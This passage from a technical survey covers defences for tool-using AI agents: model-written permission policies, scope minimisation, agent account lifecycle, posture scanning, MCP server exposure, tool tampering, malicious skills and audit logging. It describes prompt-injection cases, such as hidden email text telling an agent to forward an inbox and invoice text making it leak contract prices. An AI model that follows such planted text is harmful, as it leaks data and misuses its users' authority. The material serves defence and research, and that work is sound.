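ScopeGate also requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation. Applied strictly, this would prevent a clerk from adding a supplier to the hold list while the agent is running. A company would probably want to allow such changes through a system that the agent can't write to.

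### Progent: rules that change during a task

A fixed policy suits an agent that does the same job every day, but a general office assistant may summarise email in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. No administrator will write a policy for each request, so in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) a language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent works.

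Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a maximum number or a list of recipients. Progent checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent then receives an error and can try something else.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only allows the agent to search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for this to the policy. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model restricts Slack messages to that account. One of the recent messages contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would require permission to send email.

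The new Slack permission and the attacker's request both come from text the agent has read. Progent doesn't try to tell which is legitimate. It uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to determine whether the proposed policy P′ would allow any call that the current policy P blocks. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

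Lowering a payment limit from €5,000 to €4,800 passes this test, but raising it to €6,000 fails because the new rule would allow a payment of €5,500, which the old one blocked. Any such expansion needs approval, so text in an email can't silently give the agent more permissions.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used a tool with a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's.

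To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the reduction in these main results came from the policies the model wrote, and the results don't measure the protection from the solver. When the first policy stayed unchanged throughout the task, the AgentDojo attack rate was 2.5%, which suggests that the user's request alone usually gives the model enough information to rule out the attacker's action. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

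Shi and colleagues don't report how much delay Progent adds. Progent needs a model call to write the first policy, another after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs updating, and, if it does, another to write the update. The invoice agent makes six tool calls per invoice, so these model calls could take longer than the policy check itself.

### Permissions that no attack has used

An attack can fail because the policy blocks it or because the agent ignores it. The attack success rate counts both as successes for the defence. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested each defence on calls the agent had never made.

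The researchers generated 3,551 different tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, only some of which were necessary for the task. If a task required reading one file, for example, the test might also propose reading a different file or sending money to a stranger. The researchers then calculated the share of unnecessary calls each defence allowed, counting an irreversible payment 27 times as heavily as a harmless read. They also ran the tasks with and without each defence.

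For the results in the table, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would allow a call, and AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes once per task. Claude Code's Auto mode uses a classifier to judge each call. The first figure for Auto mode covers slightly fewer calls.

| Control | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without the control | Tasks completed with it |
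|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tool names | 35.5% | – | – |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Exact tools and arguments, taken from the answers | 0.2% | – | – |

Progent and AC4A left about the same amount of unnecessary access open, but AC4A reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third, while Progent didn't reduce it. A company that compared the two only on unnecessary access would miss the drop in completed tasks, which its staff would notice first.

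The list of tool names left more than three times as much access open as Progent did, which shows the value of checking each call's arguments. Progent's figure counts each call once, at the earliest point where it could occur. The figure falls to 3.4% when calls are counted at every step of the task, because the policies become narrower as the agent works. Progent, AC4A and Permission Assistant differ too little in how much access they leave open to be ranked reliably. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels in these tests, and the researchers' rules supplied the rest.

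### MiniScope: permissions for a plan

Progent controls the arguments of tool calls, but many outside services offer only broader OAuth scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to choose the smallest set of scopes that a plan needs. The agent first submits its planned tool calls, and MiniScope then uses the services' documentation to identify which scopes permit each call.

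Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose the invoice agent needs to look up a supplier and the date of a payment, and the finance system offers these scopes:

| Scope | Functions permitted | Supplier lookup | Payment date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers | 2 | Yes | No |
| Read payments | 2 | No | Yes |
| Check payment status | 3 | Yes | Yes |

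Granting the narrowest scope for each lookup would give the agent four functions, two from each scope. The "Check payment status" scope covers both lookups with three functions. Such overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

MiniScope solves this as an optimisation problem. For each scope v, it sets x(v) to 1 if the agent should receive the scope and 0 if not. It then minimises

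Σ cost(v) · x(v)

under the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it permits. MiniScope shows the user any new scopes, and the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. A separate checker holds the real credentials and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

The team tested this on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared the solver's choices with those of language models given the same plans and documentation. For requests spanning several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many functions as necessary on average, and Qwen 3's permitted 2.19 times as many. The team also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's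 Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions when scopes covering 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope increased running time by 1% to 6%. In the multi-application tests, an average request took 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds with GPT-5 choosing the scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues measured neither attack success nor task completion, so their results can't be compared directly with Progent's.

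Counting functions is also a crude measure of risk. A scope that can delete every contract might count as one function, while one with five ways to read a public calendar counts as five. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope relies on this cost model without discussing whether the best answer is unique. A plan might work with either a scope that can read every contract or one that can edit a single contract, and neither is simply the smaller permission.

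MiniScope can't prevent misuse within an approved scope. If the scope lets the agent send email, hidden text in what it reads can still change the recipient. Rules on tool arguments, like Progent's, can guard against this.

### Choosing a plan that needs less

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given, but Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to start with the plan itself, because an unnecessarily intrusive plan can make excessive permissions look essential.

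The agent could replace the unreadable scan by asking the supplier for a clean copy. If it plans to upload the scan to a conversion service instead, that plan requires permission to send the file to an outside company. A solver would include this permission in the minimum, and a clerk who saw only that plan might conclude that the task couldn't be done without it.

Zhou and Zhang propose choosing among all the plans that would do the job well enough. For a goal g and a required quality q, let Π_q(g) be the set of adequate plans. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan with

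π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

For the scan, the sets might be:

- G = {read mailbox, search contracts, schedule payments, email suppliers}
- A(ask for a copy) = {read mailbox, email suppliers}
- A(upload the scan) = {read mailbox, send files to the conversion service}

The grant permits the agent to ask for a copy but not to upload the scan. If the grant permits several plans, the agent should also weigh how much access and disclosure each one involves, what it costs and how much work it leaves the user. If it permits none, the agent can request a limited extension of the grant, offer a partial result or ask for clarification.

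Deciding which plans are adequate is difficult. A clean copy might take three days to arrive, which is fine for an invoice due next month but not for one due tomorrow. Some plans are also hard to compare, such as one that needs more confidential data from inside the company and another that discloses a little data outside it. An agent may also need access to some records before it can tell which plans are possible. For this case, Zhou and Zhang suggest a first grant that permits only limited exploration.

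They support the argument with examples but have not tested it in an experiment. A model might also fail to find the less intrusive plan. The company would then get less work done, but security needn't be weaker, because a decision point that enforces G will still refuse the upload. Choosing the plan early mostly helps the agent avoid getting stuck halfway through a job.

### How a limit can disappear

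A correct access policy can still fail if the software that enforces it leaves out some of its conditions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send an approved summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records both the document and the recipient. But the credential that the system creates for the mail service carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent then addresses a message to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the message.

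No component made a mistake in its own check. The limits disappeared between the policy and the credential, and verifying the credential more carefully wouldn't restore them. Zhou and Zhang state the missing condition as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α describes these effects in the policy's own terms, such as "summary sent to Bob", and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Every effect the controls allow must be one the policy permits. Allowing a message to Bob breaks this condition because P does not permit it.

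The invoice agent's payment token has the same weakness. Its scope, "payments:schedule", doesn't restrict the supplier or the amount. If the payment tool's server checked only the token, the €5,000 limit and the hold list would have no effect. The company can put these limits in the token, if the receiving service supports them, or enforce them before the call reaches the service. Enforcing them beforehand works only if the agent has no other route to the finance system.

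Limits can also fail within a single program. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts greater than the ceiling. Many programming languages have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which is neither greater nor smaller than any number, so a call with that value passed. Mellafe Zuvic found the error in testing and now requires a finite number within the permitted range.

Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts to make such gaps easier to find. Each tool's contract would list the resources it can access, the data it can send, the possible recipients and the changes it can make elsewhere. A program could compare this list with the policy before allowing a call. Developers would have to keep the contracts up to date. If a tool began forwarding invoices to an outside service, its old contract would be wrong even if the tool's name and arguments stayed the same.

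The condition only limits which calls get through, so a system that refuses every call satisfies it. A company therefore also has to measure how much legitimate work its controls block.

### Creating and retiring an agent's account

Permissions belong to accounts, which companies are often better at creating than closing. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends a separate identity for each agent, which also gives the company a single record to close when it retires the agent.

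Before the invoice agent starts work, the company should record the agent's purpose, permissions, end date and named owner. The head of accounts would be a better owner than the developer who built it, because the owner has to judge whether the agent still needs access to the contract store. If the owner leaves, the company should appoint another or suspend the agent.

SCIM can automate much of the remaining work. Once the security team approves the agent, the identity provider sends each connected application a standard request to create an account and add it to the right groups. If the agent's role changes, the provider sends an update. When the company retires the agent, the provider sends every application a request to deactivate or delete the account. SCIM's core standard defines only users and groups, so a company has to represent the agent as a user or add its own fields.

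For employees, a resignation in the personnel system usually triggers these requests. Agents don't resign, so a forgotten one can keep its access for years. A simple remedy is for the account to expire after, say, 90 days unless the owner renews it. The clerk's delegation to the agent should be handled separately and end when the clerk changes jobs, even if the agent continues to work for others.

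SCIM can't close accounts in applications that don't support it or cancel API keys that a developer copied into a settings file, and it may not stop tokens that a service has already issued. Someone has to deal with these separately when an agent is retired. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) covers agents that nobody registered.

Permissions can also outlast their purpose while the account is still in use, as with the leftover permission to edit contracts. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over a whole lifecycle. An agent may use a leftover permission properly every time and still leave it available to an attacker for months. MiniScope reduces this risk by dropping permissions when a session ends, unless the user has chosen "always allow".

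*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further with a method called PAuth, in which the user's task itself serves as the authorisation. Each service works out from the task which call to expect, and no permission remains afterwards to clean up. However, the service has to interpret the task correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may produce a broader permission than the user intended.

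### Who writes the rules

Mellafe Zuvic takes the strictest position, that no part of a policy may come from a language model, even if the model writes it before the agent starts. Otherwise the text that corrupts a tool call might also corrupt the rule for checking it. This is practical for the invoice agent, whose payment policy has six conditions. For a general assistant, somebody would have to write rules for every kind of request, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone.

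Models can write a policy that is too broad even when no attacker is involved. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which meant raising it from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent's policy specified the right tool and the right payment but didn't limit the amount, so it allowed zero, 0.01 and 12,000 as well as 1,200. The same error in an invoice agent's policy would let through a forged bill for ten times the contract price.

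A policy can also be too narrow, which probably explains much of AC4A's lost work. Policy quality also depends on the model that writes the policy. When the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote Progent's policies instead of Sonnet 5, task completion fell from 87.6% to 82.5%, and the policies allowed more unnecessary access.

Model-written policies vary from run to run. Given the same input, Progent reached the same verdict on 92.5% to 95.3% of calls from one run to another. An administrator who tests a task therefore can't be sure that the agent will have the same permissions next time. Saving an approved policy and reusing it for similar tasks would avoid this, but would be somewhat less flexible.

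Hostile text can also influence a policy update, because the model reads tool results to decide what the agent needs next. Progent's solver detects any resulting expansion of permissions, but someone has to refuse it. The solver compares the new policy only with the old one, so if the first policy allows payments of any amount, the solver does not flag an update that keeps that rule.

It is sensible for administrators to set the outer limits and for a model to write narrower rules within them. Progent supports this by checking fixed policies before the model's policy, but administrators should write the limits as prohibitions. If a fixed rule allows payments up to €5,000, Progent permits a €4,900 payment immediately, even if the model's rule for that task set a limit of €4,800. The administrator should instead forbid payments above €5,000 and payments to anyone outside the supplier list.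 The model's rule then applies to the remaining payments, and a mistake in it can misdirect at most €5,000 per payment, and only to a supplier on the list.

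## Cloud security posture management: finding agents and checking their settings

An access policy can't restrict an agent that the security team doesn't know about, and it may no longer suit an agent that developers have changed since the last review. Companies had the same two problems with rented servers and databases, and bought cloud security posture management (CSPM) tools to deal with them.

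Suppose a developer working on the invoice agent copies some supplier contracts into cloud storage for a test and leaves the storage open to the public. A CSPM tool would handle this in five steps:

1. It asks the cloud provider's management interface for a list of every server, database, storage area and account, with their settings.
2. It compares the settings with its rules. One rule requires storage to be private, so the test storage fails.
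3. It ranks the failures. Public storage full of confidential prices goes above public storage that holds the company's logo.
4. It sends the finding to the owner, or closes the storage itself if the company allows automatic repairs.
5. It repeats the scan, which confirms the repair and picks up anything that has changed since.

The first step works for cloud resources because the provider has a list of what it rents out, but nobody has a comparable list of a company's agents. A posture tool has to assemble an agent's record from several places. For example, the invoice agent's program is in the cloud account, its model is with an outside provider, and its permissions are in the identity provider.

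| What to list | Where to read it | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's configuration | Changes that an outside provider makes under the same model name |
| Instructions | The code repository or agent platform | Instructions in the documents the agent reads |
| Tools and versions | The configuration file and each MCP server's published list | Changes in the code behind a tool |
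| Credentials | The identity provider and the company's store of secrets | Keys that someone copied into a file |
| Memory | The agent's database or files | Whether an attacker planted any of it |
| Data sources | Tool permissions and network rules | Data that reaches the agent through another agent |
| Owner | The agent register and the staff directory | Whether the owner still pays attention |

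The record can track the instructions with just a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Otsuka and colleagues also suggest hashing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but a company can do that only for a model it runs itself. The record should also state whether the agent's memory is erased at the end of a session. Kim and colleagues point out that attackers can plant false information in persistent memory and search it for private data.

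### One record and five checks

After a year in service, the invoice agent's record might look like this:

```yaml
agent: invoice-agent
owner: head of accounts (left on 31 October)
model: hosted, fixed version
instructions: hash 9c41e0 (approved hash 52b7aa)
memory: notes on suppliers, kept between sessions
data sources: invoice mailbox, supplier contracts
tools:
  mailbox: version 2.3.1, token required
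  contracts: version 1.8.0, no token required
  payments: version 4.0.2, token required
  email: latest version, token required
permissions of its own account:
  read mailbox: last used today
  search contracts: last used today
  send email: last used today
  schedule payments: never used
```

Five simple rules each produce a finding:

| Rule | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has used each permission in the past 90 days | Its own account has never scheduled a payment, because it pays with tokens that a clerk delegates | Remove the permission |
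| Each tool has a fixed version | The email tool updates itself | Fix it at the version that somebody reviewed |
| The owner still works here | The owner left in October | Appoint another or suspend the agent |
| The instructions match the approved copy | The hashes differ | Review the change or restore the old text |
| Each tool server requires a credential | The contract server accepts any caller | Require a token |

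The contract server should come first, because anyone who can reach it can read the prices without using the agent. The unused payment permission probably comes second, because an attacker who took control of the agent overnight could use it to schedule payments without a clerk's involvement.

Some findings flag settings that are correct. An agent that files an annual report uses some of its permissions only once a year, so automatically removing permissions unused for 90 days would break it. The agent's owner has to decide whether to keep them, which is another reason to quickly assign an owner to any agent without one.

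Ordinary access faults like these seem to make up much of the trouble people have with agents. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) is a study of OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's device. It covers 521 weaknesses from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Access faults made up 35.3% of them and prompt injection 16.7%. People post about the problems they notice, so the shares don't measure how often each kind occurs.

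### Permissions that are dangerous together

All five repairs would still leave the invoice agent able to leak the contracts. It can read confidential prices, it reads text from strangers, and it can send email. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft:

| Private data | Outside text | Way to send data out | What hidden text in an invoice could achieve |
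|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Distort the agent's work, but not get the prices out |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, because the agent never reads it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Send unwanted messages, with no prices to put in them |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Send the prices to the attacker |

A posture tool can check for the combination if someone has labelled each tool with its properties. Labelling takes some thought. The contract store, for example, supplies outside text as well as private data, because suppliers drafted some of the clauses. If one agent reads another's notes, the posture tool should treat the first agent as exposed to everything the second reads, even if the first never reads outside text itself.

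The invoice agent needs all three properties to do its job, so this check will fail at every scan. The company can still narrow one of them. For example, the contract tool could return only the price and terms for the supplier named on the invoice, which would leave no rivals' prices to steal. The posture tool should then record the exception, its reason and a review date. Otherwise staff will learn to ignore the warning, and they may also ignore it for an agent that doesn't need all three properties.

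The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that reads outside text and can schedule payments is dangerous even without access to private data, so a company should write a separate rule for that combination.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

All of this assumes that the invoice agent has a record. Employees can set up an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone, so the company has to look for unrecorded agents in at least three kinds of places.

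On laptops, device-management software can list the installed programs, the running processes and the settings files where many agents list their MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that a local MCP server starts only when an agent needs it, so a scan of running processes will miss it while the agent is idle. A home-made agent may show up only as a Python program, and an employee's personal laptop won't show up.

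In business applications, an administrator can list the outside programs that employees connected and any agents they built with the application's own tools. Such a list would have shown the "Allow All" permissions that a Vercel employee gave to Context.ai. It misses agents that work through an employee's logged-in browser, and it covers only applications the company manages.

A cloud provider's interface lists the servers, accounts and hosted agents in a company's cloud accounts, and traffic records show which servers contact a model provider. This search doesn't cover accounts that someone opened with a personal credit card, and it can miss agents and servers that exist only briefly. Of 464 public MCP servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded three days later. Padilla attributes this partly to test deployments and to laptops going offline. A weekly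 scan would miss many such servers, so the posture tool should also respond whenever the cloud provider reports a new resource.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically comparing the register with the live agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't registered. Refusing access protects the finance system even from agents that no scan has found, but not from an agent that uses an employee's password or session.

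### How many servers are exposed

A company can also examine its own systems from the internet, as an attacker would, and several research teams have done this for the whole internet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

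| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, let any caller read more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. A posture check for missing authentication would have caught it.

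Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. This is weaker evidence about carefully run company servers, because enterprise access controls kept the team from testing 316 other servers.

Padilla searched more widely in July 2026, using eleven sources that included package registries and records of website certificates. Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some of these required a fixed token or an API key instead. In one of the four search runs, Padilla counted the servers that let callers use their tools without a credential and found 106 of 464 (23%). The tests also led to 68 vulnerability reports, including one about a document-search tool open to SQL injection.

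Both studies cover only servers that a stranger can reach. They give no estimate for servers inside company networks or on laptops, and Padilla thinks the local ones may be the majority.

Estimates of how many OpenClaw instances are exposed differ so much that they are hard to use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mentions scans that found over 900 gateways without authentication. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, cite 55,561 instances visible through Shodan, and *ASTELD* (2026) cites live checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 facing the internet. These figures are all second-hand, and an instance that faces the internet may still require a password. The causes of exposure that *ASTELD* gives are more useful, because a rule can check for them. OpenClaw's gateway should accept connections only from its own machine, but users often expose it by misconfiguring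 Docker or moving it to a cloud server.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool can also change after it passes review. Security researchers call it a rug pull when someone changes a tool to exploit the trust it has earned. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several forms, including a new description, a new server address and a compromised component inside the tool. It also warns that current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

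In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often tools change by downloading the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address. In 40.6%, the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, for example through a rewritten description. The most worrying are the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of these moves may have been ordinary changes of hosting company, but a client that relies on the name would also follow a malicious move.

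The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a company has to save its own copy of a tool's description if it wants to check later what the description was on the day it approved the tool.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand. Only 56% were correct overall. The scanner was right 93% of the time about software components without a fixed version, but only 17% of the time about command injection, where the danger depends on how the program later uses a value. Rules that flag unfixed versions are therefore among the more dependable checks a posture tool can run.

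#### Pinning and signed definitions

The simplest defence is version pinning, in which the company records the exact version it reviewed and refuses any other. A publisher may be able to put new code under an old version number, so it is safer to record a hash of the files as well. The drawback of pinning is that security fixes no longer arrive automatically and somebody has to review each update.

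A company can't pin the code of a tool that runs on somebody else's server. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that would at least fix the definition. The tool's provider writes a definition containing the name, description, expected inputs and outputs, version and required permissions, and signs it. The agent's program rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

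| Version | Hash of the definition | What the agent's program does |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Uses the tool |
| Same | Different | Reports tampering and asks for approval again |
| Newer | Different | Asks for approval of the new version |
| Older | Different | Allows it, warns or blocks, depending on company policy |

With this scheme, a stranger can't publish a convincing copy of the payment tool without stealing the provider's private key. A provider who adds a malicious sentence to the tool's description either invalidates the signature or triggers a new approval request.

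ETDI may not stop a change made only to a tool's code. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a provider keeps a wallpaper tool's name and version but alters it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload what it finds. The tool's definition could stay the same. They suggest including a hash of the tool's technical interface, which would reveal a new function or argument, but this change requires neither. A container like AgentBound's, which limits the files and hosts a tool can reach, would be a better defence here.

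ETDI also needs both tool providers and agent developers to adopt it. Bhatt and colleagues have published a working implementation but no measurements of how it performs. They acknowledge that it is hard to design approval requests that users will read. This matters a good deal because half of the servers with several versions have changed something.

#### Testing what a tool returns

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a tool has changed by comparing its behaviour over time instead of its definition. When the company approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a set of test requests and stores the responses. Later it repeats a secret selection of those requests and refuses the tool if the new responses differ too much from the stored ones.

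They also tested 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the pinned versions stayed the same. In three cases the change appeared after the same versions were reinstalled, perhaps because a component inside the tool had changed. A fixed version number therefore doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, though the study doesn't suggest that any of the seven tools was malicious.

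The method can detect only changes that its test requests reach. If a change affects one response in ten, 30 random requests will all miss it about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If it affects one response in a hundred, they will all miss it about 74% of the time. In an experiment with deliberately altered tools, two tools always passed because none of the stored requests reached the altered part. When an agent used ProbeID to check its tools, the number of tasks with corrupted data fell from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16.

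Chen and colleagues point out that a tool would also pass if it returned the right answer but secretly sent a copy elsewhere. Testing the invoice agent's payment tool could also schedule a real payment, so the company would have to test it against a copy of the finance system.

### Skills and unreliable scanners

Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task, often with scripts. A clerk might download one for reading customs forms. The scripts usually run with all the user's permissions, and the instructions go straight to the model, so a malicious skill can attack through either.

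Marketplaces scan their skills, but the results vary widely between scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

The team then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project around it. A skill that reads passwords, for example, is less suspicious if it belongs to a password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. That figure may be too low, because the model read at most three code files per project and 100 lines per file. The team also left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest failure rates, because its skills have no surrounding project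 on GitHub.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have stronger evidence in *Do Not Mention This to the User* because they ran the suspicious skills. They searched the text and code of 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 for 14 attack patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched its files and network traffic. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

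The 157 malicious skills make up 0.16% of the total. This is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues never ran 94,093 of the skills and their test would have missed any attack that waits longer than 60 seconds. More than half of the 157 came from a single attacker who imitated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them. Registries also delete malicious skills when they find them, so any later count will miss those, as *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) warns about its own data.

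*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate, with 400 confirmed malicious skills in a set of about 150,000. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already ran security checks, so passing a marketplace's checks is weak evidence that a skill is safe. A warning from a single scanner also isn't strong evidence of an attack.

Where a skill comes from can matter as much as its contents. Some marketplaces only link to a skill's GitHub project. If the project's owner renames their account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that someone could have taken over this way, including one with 2,032 downloads. A company can avoid the problem by copying each skill it approves into its own repository and letting agents load skills only from there.

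### How often to check

Nobody seems to know how often a company should repeat these checks. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that focusing on entries that had changed before would miss changes in others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and regularly checking every entry, but it covers only registry descriptions, not how often to check live tools. For the invoice agent, the program could compare hashes each time it starts, which takes almost no time, and leave the slower searches for unregistered agents to a daily scan.

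### Identical settings, different actions

Correct settings come fairly close to guaranteeing that a conventional server behaves safely. A private storage area, for example, blocks unauthorised users every time. An agent's settings determine what it can do, but the model still chooses which of those actions to take. The Directorate warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model or differences in the surrounding text.

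Suppose the company runs two copies of the invoice agent with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. The packaging supplier bills the same delivery twice, under two invoice numbers. One copy notices the similarity and emails the supplier to ask about it. The other schedules a second payment of €4,800. Both copies pass all five checks and every hash matches. The posture tool has the same record for each, so the company can tell them apart only by looking at what they did.

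## Security information and event management: recording and detecting what agents do

To find out which copy of the invoice agent paid the packaging supplier twice, someone has to read the records of what each copy did. Companies already collect such records in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, and most of its functions work for agents. Recording enough about each action to explain it is harder, and telling a hijacked agent from one that is doing its job is harder still.

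### From a log line to an investigation

*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) lists the usual parts of a SIEM. For the invoice agent, they would work in this order:

1. **Collect.** The mail server, contract store, finance system, identity provider and gateway all send their logs to one place. Logs from hosted agents have to come from the vendor. Elastic, for example, collects ChatGPT Enterprise logs that cover agents' runs, their memory access and their calls to connected services.
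2. **Convert.** One system's "sender" is another's "user", so the SIEM maps both to the same field.
3. **Correlate.** Rules look for patterns across events. In Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, each rule has a severity from 0 to 16 and a counter of how often it has fired within a rolling time window.
4. **Alert.** The SIEM puts the matching events in front of an analyst.
5. **Investigate.** The analyst pulls up related records and works out what happened.

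Agents cause the most trouble in the last step, because ordinary records leave out most of what an analyst needs to know about them.

### Why an ordinary log misleads

Suppose hidden text in the packaging supplier's invoice has made the agent email a rival's prices to the supplier's registered address. The ordinary logs might contain this:

```text
contract store  10:02:11  invoice-agent  read contract of supplier 118250
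mail server     10:02:19  invoice-agent  sent message to supplier 104872
```

Both lines are accurate and look like routine work, but nothing connects them to each other, to the invoice or to the clerk who started the task.

If an agent acts through an employee's session, investigators might pursue that employee, even if they were away at the time. If several agents share an API key, investigators would be unable to tell which one acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems. At that ratio, an analyst would find no entry in the staff directory for more than 99% of accounts.

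Splitting work among several agents makes errors harder to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a payment that goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents have each made part of the decision. Their logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which one caused the error.

### What an agent's record needs

| Field | What an investigator learns | Best source |
|---|---|---|
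| User | Whose instruction started the task | The login or delegated token |
| Agent and version | Which copy acted, with which instructions | The agent register and process identity |
| Model version | Whether a model change came just before the problem | The model provider's response |
| Grant | What authority the agent had, and until when | The identity provider |
| Source of the triggering text | Whose words could have prompted the call | The agent's program |
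| Tool call and arguments | What the agent tried to do | The gateway |
| Policy verdict | Whether the decision point allowed it, and under which rule | The decision point |
| Result | What actually happened | The tool server |
| Trace identifier | Which events belong to the same task | The agent's program, which passes it to every other system |

The source of the text that triggered a tool call is the difficult one to record, because a model reads all its input at once and nobody can say for certain which sentence led to the call. But the agent's program can record where each piece of text in the input came from, which gives a list of possible sources.

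*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a similar record, which links the session, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call and the token. An investigator could then find which calls in a session used a particular token after the plan changed.

With these fields, the stolen price list leaves a much clearer trace. Some values are the same for the whole task:

```yaml
trace: 5e81c0
user: clerk-207
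agent: invoice-agent, copy 2, version 14
model: hosted, fixed version
grant: process invoices from the shared mailbox
```

The rest differ at each step:

| Step | Sources in the model's input | Tool call | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk | Read message 8841 | Allowed | Invoice from supplier 104872 |
| 2 | Clerk, message 8841 | Search contracts for supplier 104872 | Allowed | Agreed price of €4,800 |
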